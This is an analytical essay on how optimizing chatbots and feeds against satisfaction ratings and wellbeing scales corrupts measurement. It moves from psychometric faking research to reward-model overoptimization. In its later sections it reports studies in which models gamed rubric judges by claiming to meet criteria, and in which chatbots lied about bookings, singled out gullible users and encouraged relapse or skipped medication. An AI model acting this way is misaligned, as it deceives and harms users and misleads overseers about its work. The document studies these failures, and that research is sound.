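Alpha tends to fall when many people approach the top of the scale, because their scores then differ less. Salgado (2016), in *A Theoretical Model of Psychometric Effects of Faking on Assessment Procedures*, describes faking as a homogenization of scores, which raises the mean, shrinks the standard deviation and thereby lowers reliability. The data from 46 studies of one Big Five questionnaire fitted this model. If the standard deviation shrinks to a fraction u of its earlier value while random error stays the same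 size,

new reliability = 1 − (1 − old reliability)/u².

If the standard deviation shrinks by 10%, a reliability of 0.83 falls to 0.79. This is still above the usual minimum of 0.7 to 0.75, so a reader who only checks whether alpha is acceptable would not notice a problem.

Both accounts can be true, since a population can include people who differ in how much they exaggerate and people whose answers have reached the top of the scale. The two effects can also cancel, so an unchanged alpha is very weak evidence that nothing has happened. The item correlations and the distribution of answers are more informative, but researchers often don't report them.

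### Factor structure

Schmit and Ryan (1993), in *The Big-5 in Personnel-Selection*, gave a clear early demonstration that pressure can change the structure of answers. Five factors fitted students' answers to a common Big Five questionnaire, but not job applicants' answers. Schmit and Ryan suggested that the applicants' answers also reflected an "ideal-employee factor". Klehe, Kleinmann and colleagues (2012) explain in *Responding to personality tests in a selection context* that the items still loaded on their intended traits, but some items from different traits also loaded on this additional factor, which described somebody hard-working, likeable, considerate and organized.

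This makes the traits harder to tell apart. Seitz and two colleagues found correlations of 0.52 to 0.81 between the Big Five traits in a sample of applicants, whereas a meta-analysis of research samples had found 0.17 to 0.43. However, *Personality Test Validation Research*, a study from Virginia Tech, found almost no difference in these correlations between applicants and current employees. Perhaps employees who fill in a questionnaire for their employer also want to look good, which would make them a poor baseline.

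A wellbeing scale with a single construct is in a worse position than a Big Five questionnaire. Schmit and Ryan could find an extra factor because it linked items that were supposed to measure different traits. On Diener's scale, all five statements are supposed to go together anyway. Suppose a chatbot adds an influence B that varies between users and affects each statement in proportion to its loading, so that

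xⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼ(C + B) + εⱼ.

A one-factor model fits these answers perfectly, but the factor is now C + B. The usual statement that "a single factor fitted the data well" would therefore be true but would not help detect this change.

To detect B, a developer would have to include scales for other things that the chatbot might influence. If scores for life satisfaction, sleep quality and closeness to friends began to correlate much more strongly than before, a general tendency to give rosy answers would be one explanation. (Another would be that the chatbot really did improve all three for some users.)

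### Measurement invariance

The study most like the two-item example is *The Psychometric Costs of Applicants' Faking*. Krammer and colleagues (2017) gave three personality scales to 243 applicants to an Austrian teacher-training college. Half a year later, the same people were randomly assigned to answer again honestly, to fake a good impression, or to reproduce their earlier answers. The answers of those told to fake violated even weak invariance, so the loadings had changed. The faking they had done as real applicants left weak invariance intact but added a uniform bias to the answers. A researcher could therefore still interpret the applicants' correlations but not the difference in their average scores.

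This suggests that invariance testing can catch what alpha and factor analysis miss. But it has two weaknesses against an optimizer, both of which follow from the model.

If the construct rises by δ, the average answer to item j rises by λⱼδ, where λⱼ is the item's loading. If a chatbot inflates each answer by λⱼδ without changing the construct, the averages match those after a real improvement, and the data pass a test of scalar invariance. With equal loadings, this happens if the chatbot adds 0.4 points to the answer to each of the five statements, which raises the total by the same two points as in the example. The test can only detect bias that is not proportional to the items' loadings.

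Even when bias affects items unevenly, an analyst has to decide which items to trust. Suppose the chatbot raises people's answers to four of the five statements by a point without making them more satisfied. The average answers would be the same if satisfaction had really risen and the fifth statement had become harder to agree with. An analyst who prefers the explanation with the fewest changed intercepts will wrongly conclude that satisfaction rose, because that explanation changes one intercept instead of four.

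An intercept can change without manipulation. A user who has paid off a large debt might agree much more strongly that their life conditions are excellent but feel no different about the past. Users may also come to understand the statements differently, which is known as response shift.

For a wellbeing scale, the informative study would randomly assign people to an AI system optimized on the scale or to an otherwise similar one, then test measurement invariance between the groups and compare them on an outside measure. Studies of job applicants are only a partial substitute, because most chatbot users have no reason to care about their score. Applicants also have to guess what an employer wants. Klehe and colleagues report that people in selection procedures usually identify only a third to a half of the requirements, and that some are much better at it than others. A chatbot that treats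 all its users alike might therefore shift their answers more evenly than applicants shift their own. An even shift is the hardest kind to detect, though personalization would make it less even.

### Correlation with outside criteria

For a long time, the best argument against worrying about faking was that personality scores kept predicting job performance. In a 1990 study of US Army personnel, Hough and colleagues reported that these correlations largely held even among respondents who seemed to describe themselves too favourably. In 2012, Klehe and colleagues still wrote, in summarizing the field evidence, that distortion seemed unrelated to how well the tests predicted outside criteria.

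Two recent meta-analyses contradict this. *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, by Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, compared honest and motivated respondents in 80 matched pairs of samples. The motivated respondents were either real applicants or people instructed to fake. Their scores' correlations with outside criteria were 0.05 to 0.08 lower, depending on the trait, or 64% to 72% of the honest correlations. The decline also appeared in the 25 pairs that involved real applicants.

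*Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues) reports a validity correlation of 0.27 in low-stakes settings and 0.12 in high-stakes settings for matched samples. The difference was much smaller across unmatched studies, at 0.17 against 0.13. The matched comparison deserves more weight because unmatched studies can also differ in their jobs and questionnaires. Validity was lower in high-stakes settings in both comparisons, but the size of the loss is still uncertain.

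Earlier researchers could have missed the decline partly because it is small in absolute terms. The figures from Speer and colleagues imply an honest correlation of around 0.2. A study would need roughly 4,100 people in each group to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a drop from 0.20 to 0.14. A company that re-estimated the correlation with 200 users would learn very little from finding "no significant change".

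Hough's result also remains partly right. *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (2025), a review of recent research, concludes that faking lowers validity but leaves meaningful predictive value. That may be enough for an employer who only wants to rank applicants somewhat better than chance.

A correlation with job performance isn't enough to show that a scale still measures its construct. Some psychologists argue that faking is a good sign, because somebody who can work out what an employer wants and present themselves accordingly may do the same at work. Klehe and colleagues found some support for this when they put 149 people through a simulated selection process. The ability to identify what the selectors were looking for helped explain the link between the ideal-employee factor and performance in work simulations. But Tett and Simonet (2021) object in *Applicant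 Faking on Personality Tests* that a conscientiousness score which predicts performance through social skill no longer measures conscientiousness. They consider faking just as much of a problem when it strengthens the correlation as when it weakens it.

Their objection matters even more when a developer wants to raise the construct itself. A prediction can be enough for an employer, but a chatbot company that claims to make people more satisfied with life needs their satisfaction to have risen. In the two-item example, all the outside correlations remained even though the gain was entirely false, so the company would have to check whether the average of an outside measure, such as ratings from users' spouses, had also risen. A second questionnaire that users fill in themselves is less useful, since the chatbot may have influenced the answers to both.

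### Sensitivity to change

A scale is sensitive to change if its scores move when the construct does. Researchers often summarize this with the *standardized response mean*, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. If the total's retest correlation is 0.8, the changes have a standard deviation of 4.6 × √(2 × 0.2), or about 2.9. The false two-point gain then gives a standardized response mean of about 0.7, which is a moderate to large effect by the usual rules of thumb. A team could cite this as evidence that the scale is well suited to tracking the chatbot's benefits.

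Meanwhile, the scale may have become less sensitive to real changes. A user whose satisfaction falls by two points while the chatbot inflates their answers by two points will appear stable. Scores near the maximum of 35 also leave little room for real improvement to show. A ceiling like this may partly explain the slightly smaller spread of scores that Hu and Connelly found among applicants, and it would affect more scores as the optimizer kept raising the average.

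Researchers could find the damage only by comparing changes in the score with changes in other evidence, such as interviews or the judgement of people who know the user. For example, they could check whether losing a job or a partner still lowers users' scores as much as it did before the optimization. A study of the scale's sensitivity done before launch can't show whether this has changed.

### Norms and cut-offs

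Norms show how a score compares with those of a reference population, and cut-offs divide scores into categories. Both depend on the level of the scores, so a shift in level can make them seriously misleading even if every correlation stays the same.

If the totals in the example are roughly normal, 37% of users reach the "satisfied" band before the two items rise and 54% afterwards. The share of users below the neutral score of 20 falls from about 17% to 8%. If the company offers extra support to everybody below 20, more than half of the users who would have received it no longer qualify, even though none of them are better off.

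One remedy is to collect new norms. Seitz points out that if everybody's scores shifted by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and a suitable reference sample would be enough to interpret the scores. For instance, an employer could compare applicants with other applicants. But people's scores shift by different amounts, and when an employer hires only a small share of applicants, most of those it selects will have faked their answers.

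New norms for a wellbeing score could themselves do harm by hiding inflation. If the company recalculates the norms from users of the optimized chatbot, their inflated scores will look average. The new norms can't show whether a total of 26 still reflects the same satisfaction as before. To find out, researchers would have to compare users and non-users with the same score on a measure that the optimized system hasn't influenced.

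The problem shows up as a higher average score, which routine reports include. But the company was hoping for a higher average, so it could mistake the problem for success.

### Does earlier validation still count?

Developers who adopt an established scale can cite decades of validation research. Philosophers disagree about how much that research shows, even before the scale becomes an optimization target.

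Anna Alexandrova argued in 2017 that *construct validation* gives us reason to trust wellbeing scales such as Diener's. In this procedure, researchers start from a theory of the construct, predict which other measures the scale should and should not correlate with, and compare the predictions with data. If the predictions keep failing, they revise the scale or the theory.

Lange and Grünbaum (2023) reply, in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, that construct validation only works for people who think survey data can change our theory of what wellbeing is, and many moral philosophers don't. Someone who has concluded through philosophical reflection that wellbeing consists in flourishing will think a satisfaction scale measures something else, however well its correlations fit together. Fred Feldman, for example, holds that satisfaction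 questionnaires would measure the wrong thing even if researchers fixed all their technical faults. Without endorsing his view, Lange and Grünbaum argue that construct validation can't settle whether he is right, because it already assumes that he is wrong.

The objection is serious if a company claims that its chatbot improves people's wellbeing, but much weaker if the company claims only that users have become more satisfied with their lives.

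The problem with optimized scores arises even if Alexandrova is right. Construct validation relies heavily on correlations, and the two-item example shows that every correlation can stay the same while the average becomes inflated. A developer therefore can't conclude from those correlations alone that a higher average is a benefit.

Optimization can also undermine the correlations as evidence. Lange and Grünbaum compare agreement between scales to agreement between eyewitnesses, which is persuasive if the witnesses are independent. When the people who fill in all the scales have spent months talking to one chatbot, the scales are more like witnesses who have all discussed the case with the same lawyer. Construct validation also allows researchers to revise their theories in light of the data, which is a strength in ordinary research but a risk when the data have been optimized. Researchers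 with only applicants' data might decide that conscientiousness and emotional stability were nearly the same trait, and researchers with only optimized wellbeing data could make similar mistakes about wellbeing.

Older experiments found that people reported more satisfaction with their lives after finding a dime, but Lange and Grünbaum note that replications have mostly found such context effects to be small or non-existent. So a passing influence probably doesn't change scores on a well-made scale much. However, an optimizer can try many influences on the same person for months and keep those that work, and the replications didn't test this.

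In *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science*, Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024) make a more general case for checking again, arguing that once test scores become targets, people pay less attention to how the scores relate to the construct. One of their examples is a popular test in which people judge emotions from photographs of eyes. Its internal consistency varies so much between samples that half of the estimates fall below the conventional minimum, yet researchers still compare total scores between populations. Professional guidelines already recommend estimating reliability and validity in one's own sample where possible. Higgins and colleagues also cite Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron's complaint that in wellbeing research "nearly everything correlates substantially with nearly everything else", so a few more positive correlations add little evidence.

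Some of the earlier work carries over, because the five statements still ask about life satisfaction. But concluding that a higher score means a more satisfied person requires new evidence. Loy and colleagues advise employers to treat validity evidence from low-stakes settings as provisional until they have data from real applicants. The same advice seems right for a wellbeing scale that has become a target, and the new evidence would need updating as the optimizer changes.

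### The properties side by side

The table assumes that a routine report gives the average, the standard deviation and alpha, and cites an earlier validation study.

| Property | What optimization can do | What would show the damage | Would a routine report catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest reliability | Leave it unchanged, or raise it if the bias is stable | Before-and-after correlation, compared with an unexposed group | No |
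| Alpha | Leave it unchanged, raise it through shared bias, or lower it near the maximum | Item correlations and the distribution of answers | Rarely, and a rise looks like an improvement |
| Factor structure | Add a general factor, which a one-construct scale can hide | Stronger correlations between scales for different constructs | No |
| Measurement invariance | Raise some or all intercepts | Scalar test between exposed and unexposed people, unless the bias is proportional to the loadings | No |
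| Outside criteria | Leave correlations unchanged, or weaken them | The criterion's average, and correlations re-estimated in large samples | No |
| Sensitivity to change | Create false gains and mask real changes | Score changes compared with changes in an outside measure | No |
| Norms and cut-offs | Move people across thresholds without real change | Outside measures for people with equal scores, inside and outside the system | It would show the higher average, but not whether the gain is real |

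## Satisfaction ratings and the models that predict them

In most of the examples so far, people filled in a scale themselves. When satisfaction ratings become a training target, most of the ratings a system learns from are predictions. Users rate only some of a chatbot's replies, but training requires scores for huge numbers of replies that no user will ever see, so a reward model has to predict those scores.

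### From a thumbs-up to a training signal

To train a reward model, developers typically show people two replies to the same question and ask them to pick the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and the developer usually assumes that

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_b − r_a)),

so that a reply scoring one point higher should win about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. (Thumbs arrive one at a time, not in pairs, and need a slightly different method.) The developer then optimizes the chatbot against the predicted scores, or a video app ranks its feed by them.

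If we put the actual benefit to users on the same scale as the ratings, the total error splits into three parts:

predicted rating − benefit = (predicted rating − rating from those who answer) + (rating from those who answer − rating everyone would give) + (rating everyone would give − benefit).

These are the *prediction error*, the *selection error* and the *satisfaction gap*. More ratings reduce only the prediction error. Surveying a random sample of users and getting a high response rate would remove most of the selection error. The satisfaction gap would remain even if every user rated every reply and the reward model predicted all the ratings perfectly. This gap matters a great deal when a company claims that its chatbot helps people, rather than only that people like it.

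Selection error can be large when few people answer. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, but they give a thumbs-up to only 1% of replies, while dissatisfied users give a thumbs-down to 4%. Half of the ratings will then be thumbs-up. If a more effusive version leads satisfied users to rate 2% of replies, the share of thumbs-up rises to 67%, even though 80% of users are still satisfied.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share in which Claude might have been distorting users' beliefs or taking over their decisions rose over the year. But the mix of people who rate may also have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people click thumbs-down on a broken answer, so personal conversations make up more of the ratings. The team couldn't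 tell how much of the trend this explained.

### How far a reward model can be pushed

Prediction error is the part researchers have measured most carefully. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines how the true score changes as a chatbot is optimized harder against the predicted one. Asking people for the true score at every step would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on those labels to predict its preferences. They then optimized against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

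They measured the amount of optimization by how far the model's replies had moved from those of the original model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling, where the reward model picks the best of n replies, the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

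R(d) = d(α − β log d).

In both formulas, α is the initial benefit from optimizing, and β determines how quickly the benefit wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows slowly: 100 candidates give a d of 1.9, and 60,000 give about 3.2. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score would rise from 0.90 at 10 candidates to 1.18 at 100, peak at 1.25 near 1,400, and fall to 1.16 at 60,000. A developer who saw only the predicted score would see it rise the whole way. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at 60,000.

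Regressional Goodhart, the kind that comes from independent noise, can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the predicted one, but it can't explain a fall in the gold score if the noise is normally distributed. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

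Larger reward models had a smaller β. More data generally helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the original model, the safeguard that Kwa and colleagues analysed, worked no better in this setting than stopping early. Collecting fresh labels during training looked more promising in theory. If a developer splits the same total distance into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k, under simplifying assumptions that the team didn't test.

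The gold score is itself a model's output, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation. Labels can differ from what people really want, for instance when labellers choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked. The formulas therefore describe prediction error but not the satisfaction gap.

Later work has kept the general shape and filled in some of the detail. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) looked at training methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted them as well. So getting rid of the reward model doesn't get rid of the problem. (A plain quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula shouldn't be taken too seriously.)

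Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a clean law. In their theory, with M comparisons and a divergence of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The smaller of the two sets the limit. Optimizing much beyond log M gains nothing and risks overoptimization, and data the optimization never uses is wasted. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak score with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones, though plain log M explained nearly as much.

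Extra ratings are therefore a rather weak defence. If the gain is proportional to √log M, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues also used a model in place of human raters, and list a test with human preferences as future work.

### Claiming to meet the rubric

Some developers replace the reward model with a general-purpose language model and a list of criteria, called a rubric. For a question about the pH of water, a rubric might give 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature, and 4 for noting that a pH should be reported with a temperature. The language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the points earned divided by the points available. This looks harder to game than a reward model's single score, since every point has a stated reason.

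In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on science questions. One model first learned to imitate the answers of a larger "teacher" model, which had seen the rubric and been told to score as high as possible on it. The model was then trained by reinforcement learning on the rubric reward, and after 600 steps it scored 0.830 out of 1. But a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for claiming to be correct or to meet the rubric. The same judge then regraded the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that earned each content point. This lowered the model's overall score to 0.404.

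One question asked for a derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics. One model wrote that it had presented the partition function and derived the final distribution, that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that it met the rubric criteria. It got full marks, while a second model that wrote out actual formulas got 0.648.

That second model had trained against the same judge and rubrics but started differently. It had first learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each word of the model's own attempts, rather than by imitating finished answers. The search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. Both models could have exploited the judge's weakness, but only the first came to depend on it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first model picked up a few such claims from its teacher, and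 that reinforcement learning then amplified them because the judge rewarded them.

Removing the instruction to maximize the score didn't solve the problem. In another run, the teacher was asked only for a complete answer, and the model drifted towards writing outlines with instructions to "discuss" one thing and "provide" another, without doing either. Regrading cut that model's score from 0.677 to 0.362.

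Encouragingly, the judge could detect the trick once somebody had described it. But somebody had to notice it first, and the average score didn't reveal it. The reward was also no longer much use for training. For 41.2% of the questions, all eight of the first model's sampled answers had received full marks, so the rubric score no longer distinguished better answers from worse ones on those questions.

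### Users who reward the wrong thing

Developers can tell a rubric judge what to ignore, but users reward whatever they like. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a chatbot learns when some users like things that are bad for them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations with the chatbot, and the training algorithm reinforced the best-rated conversations and discouraged the worst. The next round used the updated chatbot.

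There were four settings. In one, users described a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, and gave high ratings if the chatbot supported the behavior. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. The other two involved political questions and advice on whether to do something risky. All the users in the first experiments were "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could earn a good rating from them.

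Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then got worse. The chatbot told a chef who had survived a heroin overdose that a small dose before a stressful evening was a great idea. It assured customers that it had booked tables when the booking system was down. It also agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

The booking case differs from the chef's because the customers weren't gullible. They couldn't see the error message, so they believed they had a table and were pleased. Almost anyone's ratings can be gamed when they depend on things the person can't check.

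Most people seeking help with an addiction probably wouldn't reward encouragement to relapse, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of gameable users in that setting. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them and behaved well with everybody else. In one pair of nearly identical conversations, a man described losing his temper with his staff and his wife. When the stored profile described him as independent, the chatbot praised his honesty and offered to look into the causes. When it described him as gullible, the chatbot told him his wife needed to be more submissive.

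This would barely change the average rating. If 2% of users rate their conversations one point higher, the mean rises by 0.02 points. An invariance test comparing the old and new versions across all users would need a very large sample to detect the shift, and testing the affected users separately would require someone to think of separating them out first.

The remedies only partly worked. Adding standard safety data made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about reservations, but the chatbot learned instead to talk people out of booking, which is harder to recognize as misconduct. For example, it warned someone interested in a film festival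 that subtitles can be tiring.

Public benchmarks mostly failed to detect the harm. On one test of sycophancy, where higher scores are worse, the original model scored 0.14 and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored 0.13. The model with extra safety training scored 0.06, better than the original, but it still encouraged harmful behaviour in the setting it had been trained on.

These results don't show how many real users are gameable, since language models played all the users in the study and the team decided how they would react. The chatbot also had a profile that hinted at who was gullible. But in follow-up experiments where half the users were gameable, it could often identify them from small differences in the opening message or from a second exchange, although sometimes less reliably. The study makes it plausible that a training algorithm will find such users if they exist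 and can be identified. Using paid raters is somewhat safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, describes a milder failure with real users. The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

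OpenAI already had a primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. It believes that the thumbs data and several other changes together weakened that signal's influence. An invented example shows how this can happen without any single change looking dangerous. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 3 points higher on predicted thumbs. If thumbs have weight w in the total and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, flattery changes the reward by

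3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1.

Training discourages flattery when the weight w is below a quarter and reinforces it when w is higher. A small increase in w past a quarter can therefore reverse the effect of training, and may produce a large change in the chatbot's behavior.

OpenAI says in its account that the thumbs data probably amplified the problem, but it doesn't separate the data's effect from that of the other changes. The case is therefore good evidence that a large company's checks can miss problems with a satisfaction signal, but weaker evidence of how much damage the signal did. Prediction error doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since the A/B test results were good. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, in effect conceding that user approval can't be the deciding measure.

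### What people rate highly

Two studies provide better evidence on the satisfaction gap. Besides the rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They used another Claude model to identify conversations with what they call *disempowerment potential*, meaning that the conversation could leave the user with distorted beliefs, or that the user hands over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, typically because Claude confirmed what the user already suspected. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%.

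The ratings come from the separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of all three kinds. The team found the same pattern in every subject area, so it doesn't arise only because people who ask about relationships give higher ratings.

Among conversations in which harm seemed to have happened, ratings differed by the kind of harm. They were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, for example after sending an ex-partner a message Claude had drafted, but above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief. People can give low ratings to advice they know went wrong, but someone who has been convinced of a conspiracy against them has no reason to complain about the chatbot that confirmed it.

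This evidence is observational. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Experiments can test this, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report some in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science. They first found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In one case reported by The Decoder, a person had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer was that no bins means you take your rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up commendable.

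Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how this kind of affirmation affects people. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) described two experiments with 1,604 participants in detail. In the first, people imagined themselves in a dispute where the consensus on Reddit was that they were in the wrong, and read either an affirming or a critical reply. In the second, they spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their past with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a version in both experiments. All answers were on 7-point scales, and the table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy.

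| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. Its replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, which may be one reason for the effect on repair.

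The same replies that got better ratings made people less willing to apologize or put things right. A reward model that predicted these ratings perfectly would still push a chatbot towards flattery. The effects were smaller in the live chats, but those results are more reliable because people were discussing their own lives. Even there, people only reported what they intended to do, right after one conversation about a fairly minor conflict. It is unknown whether they apologized less in the following weeks, and in some of these conflicts they may have had nothing to apologize for.

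A reward model doesn't have to reproduce users' preference for flattery at full strength. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (another name for a reward model trained on comparisons) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, sampled 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose from increasingly large sets of them. The share of disempowering replies among its choices hardly changed. That is better than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but the general instruction to be helpful and honest did not protect against disempowering replies. The classifier was noisy, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

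### Feeds that rank by predicted survey answers

Before video platforms turned to surveys, they optimized for clicks and watch time, which are cruder targets because people watch plenty of things they wish they hadn't. Cristos Goodrow, then a vice president of engineering at YouTube, described the alternative in a 2021 post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*. YouTube asks some viewers to give a video they have watched one to five stars, and counts only videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Since most viewers never fill in a survey, YouTube trains a model on the answers it gets to predict everyone else's. It holds back some of the answers to check the predictions.

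That check is sensible, but it only measures prediction error among people who answer surveys. The held-back answers come from the same group, so the predictions will look accurate even if those people differ from other viewers.

Meta described a similar system for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, in a 2026 engineering post, *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback*. Meta asked viewers how well a video matched their interests and trained a model to predict their answers. Its earlier rules for inferring interest from behaviour had a precision of 48.3%, which means viewers disagreed with more than half of the matches the rules identified. Meta reports that ranking with the new model increased satisfaction, engagement and retention.

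These results support the claim that a predicted survey answer is a better target than watch time alone, but they are weaker evidence that viewers benefit. We would expect a higher average on the survey used to train the model whether viewers are better off or the feed has only become better at showing videos that rate well in the moment. Engagement and retention can't distinguish these cases, because a feed that is hard to put down would also raise both. The survey question is also narrow, because a video can match someone's interests even when they would rather be asleep.

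A feed does have one advantage over a chatbot here, because it mostly chooses among videos other people have made, while a chatbot can write a new reply to suit each user. In this respect the feed is much like the company that picked the best of 100 versions. The difference shrinks as creators learn which videos rank well, and would largely disappear if the platform generated videos itself.

### Rating after the consequences are known

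If people rate too early, an obvious remedy is to ask them later. A customer who gave five stars for a restaurant booking will think differently after arriving to find that the restaurant has no record of it.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), using chatbots that advised people on purchases, restaurants and online courses. When raters judged the advice immediately, a chatbot could score well by making an option sound better than it was, and training on these ratings raised satisfaction but left people worse off. In the hindsight version, raters first saw a plausible simulated outcome, such as the product turning out to lack a feature the customer needed, and then rated the advice. Chatbots trained on these later ratings helped people reach their goals more often, both in simulations and with human participants.

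Simulating the outcome before asking for a rating works because an immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and the chatbot can change those expectations just by talking. It has much less influence over the outcome itself, such as whether a laptop has the right port. Simulation also avoids a long wait for the real outcome, and the theoretical analysis in *RLHS* suggests that even outcomes simulated by the AI itself can help.

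Shopping is close to the ideal case, though, because the outcome arrives soon, the customer notices it, and it clearly follows from the advice. Sharma and colleagues' ratings suggest that hindsight would help with only some of the harm in more personal conversations. It should help with the message to an ex-partner, because those users came to regret sending it and rated accordingly. But it would do little for users who had adopted a false belief, since they were still satisfied after the damage was done and might give the same positive rating if asked again a month later.

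The delay also has to be long enough for consequences to appear. In one of Williams and colleagues' conversations, a transplant patient was unsure whether to skip a dose of the medication that prevents organ rejection. The chatbot encouraged skipping it, and the patient came back to report feeling free and liberated. The patient gave that rating after skipping the dose but well before the likely consequences. Waiting longer brings back the credit-assignment problem and may increase selection error, because the people worst affected could be the least likely to respond. Proposals to train chatbots on long-term wellbeing face the same difficulties.

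Hindsight ratings therefore seem worth collecting when the outcome is quick and hard to mistake, as with bookings, purchases or code that has to run. For advice about relationships or beliefs, a later rating still comes from a user the chatbot has influenced, so the developer would also need evidence from outside the conversation.

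## Wellbeing scales as objectives for chatbots and feeds

Asking for ratings later is one step towards the more ambitious idea of training a chatbot on how its users' lives go. Anderson and colleagues propose an opt-in wellbeing mode in which users would choose the chatbot's role. A concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks a problem through with the user, and a coach challenges the user and briefly explains why, though the user can always overrule it. The ordinary mode would remain for coding, summaries and other work that people can judge on the spot.

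To show what the ordinary mode gets wrong, they describe someone who keeps asking about ambiguous signals from a romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation, but the answer would never be rated lower for that delay if each reply were rated on its own.

### Three training signals

For training this mode, Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of signal, which differ a lot in cost.

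The easiest measure to use is a score for each reply, based on behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user live with uncertainty or consider another person's point of view. Researchers would still have to check whether these markers predict outcomes people care about. The markers are also a rubric, so they could fail as Wang and colleagues' science rubrics did. For example, a chatbot might learn to add "there may be another side to this" to every reply.

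The model that predicts outcomes from unfinished conversations, called a *value model*, requires more resources. Each reply's bonus is the resulting change in the model's prediction. Anderson and colleagues point to potential-based shaping, a 1999 technique whose bonuses can't change which behaviour is best overall, because they cancel out. If the value model predicts a life-satisfaction score of 20 at the start and 22, 21 and 24 after three replies, the bonuses are +2, −1 and +3. If the user then scores 21 on the follow-up survey, a final correction of 21 − 24 = −3 brings the total to +1, which is the survey score minus the first prediction. The correction cancels any bonus from a flattering reply that raised the prediction without improving the survey score.

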